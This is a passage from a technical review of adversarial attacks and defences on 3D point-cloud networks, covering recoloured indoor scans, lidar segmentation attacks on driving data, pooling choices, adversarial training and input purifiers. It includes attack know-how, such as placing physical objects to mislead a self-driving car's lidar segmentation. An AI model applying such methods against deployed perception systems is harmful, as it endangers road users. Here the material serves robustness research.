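Geometry alone accounts for 64% to 78% of the extra harm that a saliency map makes possible in the three networks with neighbourhood features, but only 31% in PointNet. Much of PointNet's weakness to deletion therefore seems to depend on which points matter under its particular weights, rather than on which parts of the object are prominent. As further evidence, deleting the points with the highest saliency scores in PointNet++ led PointNet to mislabel objects 14.2% of the time, hardly more often than deleting random points.

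## Attacks on networks that label each point

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change a single label, which requires changing the global feature. A segmentation network labels thousands of points, and each label also depends on features of the point itself or its surroundings. This makes some attacks harder, because a changed global feature has to outweigh the local evidence. But the attacker can also choose between trying to make every label wrong and trying to hide a single object, and may change the labels of points they haven't altered.

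In the three-point example, moving the last point to 2.7 changed only the middle point's label. Only one of the two unmoved points kept its label, so out-of-band accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy would have stayed at 100% if the network had labelled each point from that point alone.

*SegTrans* (2025), a study of attacks on image networks, argues that context can also make attacks less effective, because segmentation networks use it to correct the labels of attacked objects. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), also on images, finds a link between a network's confidence in a pixel's label and that pixel's vulnerability. The same link could plausibly hold in point-cloud networks, since a label that scores only slightly above the alternatives takes a smaller change to overturn.

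### Recolouring indoor scenes

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on point clouds, attacking three trained networks on scans from Area 5 of S3DIS. PointNet++ and ResGCN-28 received clouds of 4,096 points, and RandLA-Net received 40,960. Only ResGCN-28 pools the whole cloud into one vector and attaches that vector to every point.

To spoil the labels, the attack tries to reduce the sum

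Σ max(score of the correct label − highest other score, 0)

over all the points. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, evidently a slip.) Once a point has a wrong label, it adds nothing to the sum, so the attack can concentrate on the points that are still right. To hide an object, the attack instead reduces

Σ max(highest other score − score of "wall", 0)

over the points of that object. The CW version adds a penalty for large differences between each point and its ten nearest neighbours. The table shows the results of attacks that changed only the colours and tried to spoil all the labels.

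| | PointNet++ | ResGCN-28 | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 82.65% | 85.90% | 84% to 88% |
| Accuracy after random colour noise | 77.26% | 82.36% | 78.01% |
| Accuracy after the CW attack | 7.86% | 6.75% | 7.45% |
| Average size of the CW change (L2) | 18.27 | 4.30 | 17.06 |
| Accuracy after the PGD attack | 19.11% | 42.16% | 59.60% |
| Average size of the PGD change (L2) | 18.27 | 6.51 | 16.83 |

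The paper gives several starting accuracies for RandLA-Net, hence the range. Random noise of about the same size as the CW change lowered accuracy by only 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points. The networks can therefore tolerate a good deal of colour error if it isn't designed to cause errors in their output.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the three networks are similarly vulnerable to the CW attack. But the final accuracies are nearly equal partly because the attack was set to stop once accuracy fell below 1 in 13, or about 7.7%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the 13 classes.

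The size of the change is more informative. Attacking ResGCN-28 took less than a quarter of the change that attacking PointNet++ did, for the same number of points. However, Xu and colleagues attacked PointNet++ eight clouds at a time and the other networks one at a time. If the reported size covers a whole batch, batch size explains much or all of the difference.

They also conclude that PointNet++ is much more vulnerable than the others to the PGD attack. That comparison has a similar problem, because the attack changed the colours nearly three times as much for PointNet++ as for ResGCN-28. The difference between the two attacks is clearer. CW reduced ResGCN-28's accuracy to 18.34% or less on every cloud, while PGD left it at 99.85% on the cloud where it had the least effect, although CW also ran for many more steps.

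### Why moving points worked less well

Xu and colleagues compared attacks on colour with attacks on position, using ResGCN-28. After each step, the attack restored the 100 points whose changes contributed least, to alter as few points as possible.

| What the attack could change | Points altered by CW | Accuracy after CW | Points altered by PGD | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,635 | 9.04% | 1,130 | 12.13% |
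| Coordinates | 4,065 | 27.63% | 2,994 | 16.49% |
| Both | 2,519 | 12.57% | 2,407 | 31.14% |

Moving points was still very damaging, but the attack had to alter many more of them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the network gathers neighbours. Moving points changes many neighbourhoods, so the gradient can poorly predict the effect of a step, as in attacks on classifiers. In a check on Area 5, over 88% of the neighbouring points had changed after a coordinate attack. Changing a colour does not move the points, so neighbourhoods based on spatial distance stay the same.

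This explanation fits PointNet++ and RandLA-Net better than it fits ResGCN-28, the network in the table. ResGCN-28 chooses neighbours using features that depend on colour, so a colour attack can change its neighbourhoods too, at least after the first layer.

In the last row of the table, attacks that could change both colour and position did worse than attacks that could change only colour. A perfect search would do at least as well with both, because it could leave the positions unchanged. The coordinate results therefore reflect the difficulty of finding a harmful movement as well as the network's resistance to one.

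A better search might narrow the gap. *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) develops attacks that account for how a network's computation changes with its input. It tests them on networks that divide space into small cells and compute features only for the occupied ones. Moving a point can empty one cell and fill another, much as it can change a neighbourhood in ResGCN-28.

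Counting altered points also leaves out how far each one moved. There is no natural way to compare a movement of ten centimetres with a slightly darker shade of grey, so "more vulnerable to colour" is clear only as a claim about the number of points altered. The first version of the paper, *Attacking Point Cloud Segmentation with Color-only Perturbation* (2021), argues that changing colour is more practical because an attacker is unlikely to be able to produce the required movements in the physical world. Neither version tests an attack on a real object, and the colour attack cannot work on data from a scanner that doesn't record colour.

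### Which objects an attacker can hide

In the second kind of attack, Xu and colleagues recoloured only the points of one class and tried to make the network label them as wall. The table shows the share of those points that the network labelled as wall under the CW attack.

| Object | PointNet++ | ResGCN-28 | RandLA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 93.92% | 95.44% | 95.13% |
| Door | 93.11% | 94.71% | 95.23% |
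| Bookcase | 93.25% | 90.48% | 95.05% |
| Board | 93.16% | 96.08% | 94.29% |
| Table | 37.70% | 66.43% | 83.10% |
| Chair | 17.63% | 51.63% | 85.98% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that tables and chairs are harder to hide because their shapes are more complex. Their position probably matters as well. A whiteboard is flat, vertical and mounted on a wall, so its colour may be the main thing that distinguishes it from the wall. A chair's seat is still horizontal and still stands out in the room after it is recoloured.

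PointNet++ and ResGCN-28 seem to use this geometric evidence well. The weaker PGD attack changed only about 1% of their chair points to "wall". RandLA-Net apparently relies on it less, since both attacks relabelled more than 80% of its table and chair points. The comparison isn't exact, because the clouds for RandLA-Net came from all of Area 5 and the others came from a single office.

### Damage to the points left alone

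For each object, Xu and colleagues also report two accuracies, such as 53.76 / 77.67 for windows under the CW attack on PointNet++. According to the caption, the first number is out-of-band accuracy and the second is overall accuracy. But the second can't be the overall accuracy after the attack. The attack made the network label 93.92% of the window points as wall, so at most 6.08% of them still had the right label. Including the window points with the others would therefore bring the accuracy below 53.76%, not raise it to 77.67%.

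Perhaps the numbers are in the wrong order. If so, the gap between them depends on the share of points that belong to windows. For ResGCN-28, that share would be about 0.5% based on the CW results but at least 45% based on the PGD results. Such different shares are hardly credible, since both sets of clouds came from the same office.

The second number is therefore most likely the accuracy before the attack. This also fits the paper's text, which describes the gap as a drop, mostly within 10 percentage points for CW. The starting accuracy for doors under PointNet++ is 62.00% in the CW results and 94.67% in the PGD results, so the two attacks probably used different clouds.

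On this reading, the accuracy on unaltered points fell by the following number of percentage points.

| Object altered | PointNet++, CW | PointNet++, PGD | ResGCN-28, CW | ResGCN-28, PGD | RandLA-Net, CW | RandLA-Net, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 23.9 | 47.1 | 0.3 | 36.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Door | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 22.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Bookcase | 15.7 | 23.8 | 3.3 | 38.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
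| Board | 13.5 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 23.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Table | 6.8 | 25.0 | 9.9 | 25.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Chair | 4.6 | 19.9 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Average | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

These falls may not be entirely spill-over. If the starting accuracy covers all the points, including the windows, part of the gap could arise because windows were easier to label than everything else. But some of the 23.9-point fall for PointNet++ is almost certainly spill-over, because windows could explain all of it only if they made up about half of the points and the network had labelled every one of them correctly.

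The scene version of PointNet++ has no global vector, so damage can evidently spread without one. A colour attack doesn't change the network's centres or neighbourhoods, so the damage must have spread through the features of neighbourhoods that contained window points.

ResGCN-28 has a global vector, but it wasn't consistently less robust than PointNet++. Its average fall in performance was about half as large under CW and somewhat larger under PGD. Even where the fall was large, the global vector may not have been the cause, since 28 layers with changing neighbourhoods can also spread a disturbance across a block.

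RandLA-Net's large input, rather than robustness, could explain much of why its accuracy falls less than that of other networks. Xu and colleagues chose clouds with at least 500 points of the targeted object, and 500 points are about 1% of RandLA-Net's 40,960. If recolouring a small object also makes the network mislabel 400 points around it, those errors lower accuracy by about one percentage point in a cloud of 40,960 points and by about ten in a cloud of 4,096.

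PGD generally made smaller colour changes than CW but did more damage to the other points, even where it failed to hide the object. With ResGCN-28, under 1% of the chair points became "wall", yet accuracy on the other points fell by 31 percentage points. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. Neither attack rewards or penalises changes to the other points' labels, so the drops in accuracy are side effects. An attacker trying to change the labels of distant points might do considerably more damage.

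Out-of-band accuracy reflects the combined effect of all the shared paths, so it can't separate their contributions. Xu and colleagues did not report the damage by distance from the altered object. Doing so would help, because effects through neighbourhoods should usually weaken with distance, whereas every point receives the same global vector. A more direct test, which they also did not run, would attach the global vector from the attacked cloud to the local features from the clean one. Any change from the clean cloud's predicted labels would then be due to the global vector alone.

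### Colour or architecture?

It is unclear whether these networks fail because of how they combine features or because they rely too much on colour. In *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) investigated this by looking for small changes that make a network stop recognising a class. Their method extends Tan and Kotthaus's attack on classifiers, which moves several points at once.

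According to the paper's supplement, the attack uses integrated gradients to rank all the points by how much they support the chosen class. It starts by altering only the top-ranked point and adds 50 more whenever it stops making progress. At each step, it lowers the probability of the class at the points that originally had that label, while a penalty keeps the changes small. It succeeds once the points that still have the label overlap too little with those that originally had it.

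An attack can alter points outside the class it targets. An attack on a chair might change only part of the floor, and would then work entirely through context. A successful attack therefore doesn't show by itself whether the network was misled about the chair or about its surroundings.

Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues found the networks more vulnerable to changes in colour than in position, and changing the colour of very few points could be enough for an attack to succeed. Most of the networks withstood changes in position unless these were considerably larger. They also tended to be most sensitive to the green channel and least sensitive to the red one. An attacker may need even fewer points than these results suggest, because the attack ranks points by integrated gradients, whose signs the researchers had already found unreliable.

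The supplement shows successful attacks on the chair class for Point Transformer V3, PointNet++ and KP-FCNN, the segmentation version of KPConv. For PointNet++, the changes to position and colour were too small to see. Point Transformer V3 combines information over much wider areas than PointNet++, so these examples don't suggest that wide context makes a network easier to fool. But each network has only one example, and the networks differ in many other ways.

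The two studies suggest that the networks' vulnerability has more to do with colour than with any one architecture. Altered colours impaired five networks that combine points in very different ways, from max pooling to attention. ResGCN-28 keeps all its points throughout and has no hierarchy of coarser levels, yet the CW attack reduced its accuracy as far as that of PointNet++. The objects easiest to hide were those most like a wall in shape and position.

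Still, architecture probably affects how far the damage spreads. Training the same network with and without colour, then attacking the positions in both, could separate the effects of colour and architecture. If the version without colour resisted better, reliance on colour would be part of the weakness even when the attack leaves the colours unchanged. Attacking PointNet and PointNet++ with the same colours and the same limits would show whether neighbourhood features add to the weakness. Neither study makes these comparisons.

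Attacks on colour seem to transfer moderately well from one network to another. Xu and colleagues generated 400 clouds that reduced one PointNet++ to 7.24% accuracy. A second PointNet++ with different weights scored 34.35% on the same clouds. Clouds designed to fool ResGCN-28 reduced PointNet++ to 39.01%. Xu and colleagues describe the attacks as transferable, while Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues rate transfer as moderate to low for both colour and position.

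The two descriptions are compatible, since 34% is far below normal accuracy but far above 7%. For the transfer from ResGCN-28, the clouds also had to be converted to the input range of PointNet++. Xu and colleagues don't report how well PointNet++ labels unaltered clouds after the same conversion, so the conversion, rather than the attack, may have caused some of the fall to 39.01%.

### Outdoor and driving scenes

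RandLA-Net was no more robust on outdoor scenes. On Semantic3D, the CW attack on colour cut its accuracy from 98.25% to 16.00%. Random noise of the same size cut it to 79.30%, a much larger loss than such noise caused indoors. The results also varied more between clouds, with accuracy falling to zero on some and remaining at 90.82% on at least one.

In separate tests, the attack made the network label 94.26% of car points as high vegetation and 94.86% as low vegetation, compared with 85.30% as man-made terrain and 73.96% as natural terrain. Accuracy on the other points fell by less than one percentage point in each test, but a car accounts for few of the points in a scene this large. Accuracy before the attack ranged from 73.64% to 97.99% across the four targets, so these tests probably used different clouds too.

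Self-driving cars often rely on lidar, which records positions and the strength of the reflection but no colour. Zhu and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can fool a lidar segmentation network by placing ordinary objects in the right positions. According to Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, the attacker first searches for the positions where extra clusters of points would mislead the network most, then puts real objects there. The attacker needs a scan of the place beforehand. The new objects hide whatever is behind them but leave the other existing points unchanged, so any change to those points' labels is spill-over.

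Mahima and colleagues compared six networks on 500 scans from SemanticKITTI. PointNet and PointNet++ work directly on the points, MinkUNet, Cylinder3D and PolarNet divide the scene into cells, and SPVCNN does both. The attacks moved points, removed the most influential ones, or copied influential points and shifted the copies. The attacks that moved points used gradients of the sum of two losses, one that rewards wrong labels and one that limits the distance from the original scan.

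Their scoring also affects what the results show about how damage spreads. When they add points, one of their scores excludes the added points' labels, so it measures only the damage to the original points. When they remove points, they count each missing point as an error, because a car missing from the scan is as dangerous as a mislabeled one. That makes sense for safety, but the score then combines the removed points with any label changes among the rest. A scan that loses 5% of its points can reach at most 95% accuracy, even if no remaining label changes.

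Cylinder3D was the most susceptible of the six. It computes features from the cells of a cylindrical grid and, unlike PointNet, doesn't attach a single pooled vector to every point. Like the indoor result for PointNet++, this shows that a network can be fragile without such a global vector. It also shows that removing colour from the input doesn't make a segmentation network safe, although attacks on position may need larger changes.

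Another common approach turns the scan into a range image before labelling it. Each row of the image corresponds to one laser beam, each column to a direction, and each pixel holds the measurement made there. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit that attacks these images directly. They tested three networks that use range images on SemanticKITTI, using PGD with an L2 limit of 6.

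| Network | mIoU before the attack | mIoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LENet | 64.7% | 46.9% |
| CENet | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| FIDNet | 60.8% | 44.1% |

All three networks lost between 16 and 18 percentage points. They process the range image with filters designed for pictures, so a point's neighbours are the points in adjacent pixels, which can be many metres behind it. The results therefore don't test PointNet's global vector or the neighbourhoods that later point networks use.

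An attacker could also do more damage than the PGD figures suggest. With a limit of 0.3 on the change to each value, PGD lowered LENet's mIoU from 64.7% to 38.3%. Under the same limit, Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that do harm, lowered it to 19.5%. Square Attack did more damage despite using less information about the network, although Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks such as PGD as an upper bound on the risk.

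The PGD settings may explain why the white-box attack did less damage than the black-box one. PGD took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the limit, so if it started from the original image, a value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. With larger steps or more of them, the attack would probably be at least as damaging.

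## Experiments that change the pooling, the features or the training

Comparing PointNet with DGCNN can't show why one is more robust than the other, because they differ in layers, size, use of neighbourhoods and often training. An *intervention* changes one component, keeps the rest fixed and repeats the test. If robustness changes, that component is the likely cause.

These experiments usually require retraining the network, which changes all the other weights too. If a new pooling step makes the network more robust, it might do so directly or by leading training to different per-point features. The pooling is the cause in both cases, but the experiment doesn't show which way it works.

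### Pooling and stray points in part segmentation

The most direct evidence about segmentation comes from Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*. They trained PointNets with four kinds of pooling to label ShapeNet parts, added random outliers to the test objects, and computed mIoU on the original points only. These were "vanilla" PointNets, which have no alignment matrices, so an added point can't alter the other points' per-point features. Any change in their labels must therefore come through the global vector.

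Three of the four pooling methods estimate the *mode* of each channel, the value around which most points cluster. Histogram pooling divides the channel's range into narrow bins and picks the fullest one. RANSAC pooling tries many of the points' values and keeps the one with the most other values nearby. Truncated quadratic pooling finds the value with the smallest total squared distance to the points, but caps each point's contribution so that distant values don't affect the result. If a channel has the values 0.20, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.90, max pooling returns 0.90, while the mode is about 0.22. Adding a stray point with a value of 7 would raise the maximum to 7 without changing the mode.

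| Pooling | No outliers | Fewer outliers | 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 83% | 42% | 34% |
| Histogram | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| RANSAC | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Truncated quadratic | 83% | 83% | 82% |

With max pooling, stray points halve the mIoU on the unaltered points. Truncated quadratic pooling prevents almost all of this loss without reducing performance on clean objects. Stray points therefore affect PointNet's part labels through the global vector, but only because the network computes that vector with max pooling.

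PointNet classifiers with histogram or truncated quadratic pooling reached 84% on ModelNet40, against 87% with max pooling, so a vector of modes can describe an object fairly well. This counts against the explanation that the mode succeeds in part labelling because its vector contains no information. Such a vector would also be immune to outliers, and PointNet's part-labelling version normally receives the object's category separately, which might make up for the missing information.

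Mode pooling works less well when the extra points form a surface. Mukhaimar and colleagues trained classifiers on scanned objects from ScanObjectNN and tested them with the real background included. Accuracy fell from 84% to 73% with max pooling, from 80% to 70% with histogram pooling and from 76% to 58% with truncated quadratic pooling. A stretch of wall or floor can add so many similar points that their values become the mode.

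These tests used random and background points and don't measure a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Suppose 511 points have values near 0.2 in some channel and 513 have values near 0.9. If the values of three points in the larger group shift just outside their bin, the mode jumps from 0.9 to 0.2. A maximum can't jump like this, because it changes at most in proportion to how far the points move.

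### The same pooling with different features

Mukhaimar and colleagues also kept histogram pooling and changed the features that go into it. In separate tests, they classified ModelNet40 objects after adding outliers equal to half the number of points and after adding 10% noise.

| Features before pooling | Clean | 50% outliers | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, no alignment | 84% | 69% | 70% |
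| PointNet with alignment | 69% | 58% | 63% |
| DGCNN | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| DGCNN, neighbours within a fixed radius | 85% | 51% | 39% |
| DGCNN, only two neighbourhood layers | 85% | 70% | 63% |

Once the pooling ignores outliers, the neighbourhood features become the main weakness. Ren and colleagues suggested that a fixed radius keeps stray points out of neighbourhoods, but their evidence came from comparing finished networks. In this experiment, changing the radius while keeping the same pooling raises accuracy with outliers by 12 percentage points. Using fewer neighbourhood layers helps much more, probably because each layer spreads the effect of outliers to further neighbours, so that after several layers most points are partly affected and the mode shifts too.

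The alignment matrices made the classifier less accurate in every test, but outliers lowered its accuracy by 11 points with alignment and 15 without. This experiment therefore gives no sign that the matrices, although they are a second shared path, make outliers more harmful.

### Pooling under adversarial training

*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) examines how the choice of pooling affects adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples. The experiments used a PointNet classifier without alignment matrices on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object and coordinates between −1 and 1. The attack could change each coordinate by up to 0.05 and ran for 7 steps during training and 200 during testing.

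| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% | 0.82 million |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% | 0.82 million |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% | 0.82 million |
| Attention | 73.5% | 22.1% | 1.34 million |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% | 1.86 million |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% | 0.36 million |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% | 1.41 million |

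Median pooling comes last, although it made PointNet almost immune to Tan and Kotthaus's attack on a single point. It loses this advantage when every point can move, because all the values in a channel can shift the same way, which shifts the median too. This does not explain why it does worse than the maximum. Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that attacks on a median-pooling network raise the loss slowly, so seven attack steps produce only weak training examples. The network's accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps of the test attack, whereas most of the others had levelled off after about 200.

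They attribute the other results to how each kind of pooling affects the gradients. With max pooling, each channel sends its gradient back to only one of the 1,024 points, so the network learns nothing in that channel from the other points. Sum pooling sends the gradient to every point, but it gives an altered point as much weight as any other and makes objects harder to tell apart. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment measures only the outcome.

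DeepSym, their own design, works in four steps:

1. The shared perceptron produces 1,024 channels for each point, with every negative value replaced by zero.
2. A linear layer mixes the channels, which brings back negative values. Without it, about half the values would be zero and sorting would be unstable.
3. The network sorts each channel separately, from largest to smallest. The order in which the file lists the points no longer matters.
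4. A small perceptron, with layers of 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1, reduces each sorted column to one number. All the channels share this perceptron.

In a simpler version with a single layer, sorting lets the network learn to take the maximum, the average or another weighted sum of a column's values. Suppose the sorted column is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2). Weights of (1, 0, 0) give 0.9, the maximum, and weights of 1/3 each give 0.5, the average. Training could also produce weights such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which give 0.61. Sorting also lets a point count heavily in one channel and hardly at all in another, which attention can't do because it gives each point one weight for all its channels.

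When Sun, Koenig and colleagues trained with 20 attack steps instead of 7, DeepSym reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 percentage points more than max pooling and 6.5 more than SoftPool. Extra parameters can't explain the whole gain. SoftPool has fewer than half as many parameters as the max-pooling network and still did nearly twice as well in the first comparison, although it also shrinks the pooled vector to 256 channels. DeepSym's gains over max pooling were smaller in two other networks. With 7 training steps, it raised accuracy under attack from 21.8% to 26.9% in DeepSets and from 21.5% to 31.4% in DSS.

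A defence can also score well by making gradients useless to the attacker, a problem called *gradient obfuscation*. Black-box attacks don't need gradients, so if they do more damage than white-box attacks, the gradients must be misleading. Three black-box attacks left DeepSym with 72% to 73% accuracy, well above its accuracy under the white-box attack PGD, so there is no sign of obfuscation. Testing only with the single-step attack FGSM would have wrongly suggested that max pooling is more robust than DeepSym, since accuracy under FGSM was 72.8% with max pooling and 61.4% with DeepSym.

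### How far training alone can go

PointNet can exceed 18.5% with max pooling. Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (2021), kept the pooling and changed the training. Their most successful method first cuts an object into 27 small cubes, shuffles them like a jigsaw puzzle, and trains the network to work out which cube each point came from. Some versions also attack the network during this stage. Adversarial training on the real labels follows.

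Their test used the same budget and 200 steps as the DeepSym study. With ordinary adversarial training, PointNet scored 33.6% under attack, twice the 16.1% for max pooling in the table above, perhaps because the DeepSym study also rotated its training objects at random. Removing the alignment matrices and changing the learning-rate schedule raised this to 37.9%, and pretraining on puzzles under attack raised it to 52.1%, more than DeepSym achieved with its own training. Using DeepSym in this PointNet would show whether the two gains are additive.

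DGCNN did better still, rising from 62.0% to 67.4%. Sun, Cao and colleagues concluded that learning local features is desirable because it limits how far a disturbance at a few points can spread towards the output. If that were right, neighbourhood features would protect the global feature. A year later, in *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with black-box attacks. Their PGD scores match the earlier study's best, so they apparently tested the same networks.

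| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 90.6% | 89.7% |
| PGD (white-box) | 52.1% | 67.4% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 40.5% | 56.4% | 47.2% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 56.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 55.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

Under the most damaging attack on each network, PointNet keeps 40.5% and DGCNN 5.4%. Black-box attacks do far more damage to DGCNN and PCT than white-box attacks do, which is a sign of gradient obfuscation. Sun, Nie and colleagues attribute the obfuscation to nearest-neighbour search, which PointNet doesn't use, because gradients don't capture the effect of changing which points are neighbours.

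This undermines the best evidence that neighbourhood features make a network robust to attack. It also supports Hamdi and colleagues' suspicion that DGCNN looks strong because its gradients are misleading to an attacker. The nearest-neighbour explanation has not yet been tested by an intervention, such as attacking a DGCNN that keeps the same neighbours throughout.

### Discarding suspicious features

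Another approach keeps the pooling unchanged but filters the features that enter it. In *gather-vector guidance*, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2020, a PointNet++ classifier predicts the centre of the whole object from each of 128 neighbourhood features. Every ModelNet40 object is centred at the origin, so a prediction's error is its distance from the origin. If the error exceeds 0.08, the network discards that neighbourhood's feature before the final pooling. The hope is that altered patches of surface will give wrong predictions and so be discarded.

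The original test attacked only the classification loss. Sun, Koenig and colleagues tried two better attacks available to someone who knows about the filter. The first raises the classification loss while keeping the predicted centres accurate, so that the altered features pass the check. The second ignores the classification loss and makes the predicted centres wrong everywhere, so that the network discards features it needs. The table gives the remaining accuracy for three limits on the change to each coordinate.

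| What the attacker aims for | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class only | 30.6% | 21.4% | 5.4% |
| Wrong class with accurate centres | 20.1% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong centres only | 17.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The filter fails because it depends on features the attacker controls. Even the attack that ignored the filter left only 5.4% at the largest limit, so a stronger version of the original test would have revealed much of the weakness.

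In *CAP* (2023), Ding, Jiang and colleagues start from the view that classifiers rely on small segments or a limited set of critical points, and try to make them use more of the object. CAP replaces max pooling with attention. It scores how well each point matches each class, uses the scores as weights to compute one summary vector per class, and merges these vectors into a single global feature. A temperature setting spreads the weights over more points. CAP also adds a training loss that pulls together the global features of objects in the same class, such as two chairs, and pushes apart those of objects in different classes.

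CAP lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on ModelNet40 from 70.2% to 2.7% for PointNet and from 65.4% to 3.5% for DGCNN. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a class chosen in advance, which Tan and Kotthaus found much harder than causing any error.

In the same comparison, attacks on PointNet succeeded only 7.3% of the time when it was defended by DUP-Net, which cleans the input. Yet Sun, Koenig and colleagues had already reduced DUP-Net to 0% accuracy with an attack designed for it. A low attack success rate in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure. Ding and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on one object, and fooling CAP took a change of L2 length 16.7, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary PointNet.

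CAP is also a poor test of the idea behind it, because it changes the pooling, the training loss and, for some networks, the sampling at the same time. Ding and colleagues report that the classes' features remain entangled without the attention module, but this is not a measure of how often attacks succeed. Their method for certifying robustness applies random changes to objects and extrapolates to the largest likely effect, so it gives an estimate rather than the proof a certificate usually provides.

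### Cleaning the input

A purifier is meant to repair the point cloud before the classifier receives it. DUP-Net first removes every point whose average distance to its two nearest neighbours is unusually large, then uses a second network to fill in the surface. Liu and colleagues expected max pooling to help this kind of defence.

DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy against a CW attack on the classifier alone. Sun, Koenig and colleagues included DUP-Net's purifier in the attack. Removing points has no useful gradient, so at each step they treated the current selection of remaining points as fixed and computed gradients through those points. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the average change had to be about twice as large (an L2 length of 1.62 instead of 0.77).

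The newest purifier here, *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), itself uses local and global features. It computes a feature for each point from its nearest neighbours, max-pools these into a global feature, and attaches a copy of the global feature to every point. A small decoder then computes a shift for each point, meant to cancel the attack. Jung, Kim and colleagues argue that the global feature "remains relatively stable against local perturbations" and so helps to repair the damaged parts.

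Their experiments don't test this argument, because they kept the global feature in every version. They varied the training losses, the number of attack types used in training and the measure of distance. Since the global feature comes from max pooling, a stray point could change it a lot. An outlier filter removes many such points before APC runs, so some of the stability may come from the filter. Training APC to restore the classifier's own global feature as well as the correct class raised PointNet's accuracy under attack slightly, from 83.6% to 84.6%.

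Averaged over eleven attacks, PointNet's accuracy was 84.7% and DGCNN's was 83.4% with APC, compared with 65.8% and 69.6% with the outlier filter alone. Jung and colleagues call these white-box attacks an upper bound on the attacker's strength, but the attacks targeted the classifier without APC in front of it. DUP-Net scored about the same in that kind of test. APC is an ordinary small network with usable gradients, so an attacker who knows about it could attack APC and the classifier together.

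APC learns from several attacks at once, an idea taken from *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their *hybrid training* mixes examples with added, removed and shifted points. It raised accuracy under one shape-preserving attack from 31.4% to 76.3%, compared with 59.1% for an outlier filter and 43.8% for a network that rebuilds the surface. Combining all three gave an average accuracy of 83.45% over many attacks. Ji and colleagues assume that attackers know the type of network but neither its weights nor its defence, and build their examples on a substitute network. Their scores are therefore a fair guide to what an outsider could do, but don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

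When Jung and colleagues trained APC on one type of attack, its accuracy on ModelNet40 was 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged over all the attacks rose from 75.5% with one type to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three. The network and its features stayed the same, so the gain came from the variety of examples in the mixture.

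PointDP has faced more demanding tests. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic shapes step by step. PointDP first partly drowns the attack in fresh noise,

noisy cloud = √α · input + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α sets how much of the input survives, and then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. A separate encoder summarises the whole input in one vector that guides the reconstruction. The purifier therefore has a global feature of its own, computed from the attacked points, and Sun, Nie and colleagues made this vector one of their targets. Another attack approximated the gradient through the entire process of adding and removing noise.

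Under this second attack, which could change every coordinate by up to 0.05, six classifiers scored between 73.9% and 79.2%. PointNet scored 77.1% and DGCNN 79.2%, but these tests used only 128 objects, so the difference could easily be chance. Cleaning also lowered accuracy on unaltered objects by an average of 4.9 points. PointNet did clearly worse than the other five classifiers when 200 important points were deleted, scoring 61.3% while the others all scored above 72%. This may be because the diffusion model can't restore a part that is missing altogether.

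Sun, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP's success still depends on gradient obfuscation. They argue that its many random steps make useful gradients very hard to find, but accept that a stronger attack might break it. The published version, *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), points out that PointDP has an advantage over adversarial training because it needs no examples of attacks to learn from.

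These purifiers were built for classifiers and would be harder to use for segmentation, where every input point needs a label. A filter that deletes points leaves them without labels, and DUP-Net's second network creates points that weren't in the scan. APC avoids these problems because it shifts each point separately. But if it shifts a point across the boundary between a chair's seat and its back, the point may get the wrong label even if the repaired cloud looks right.
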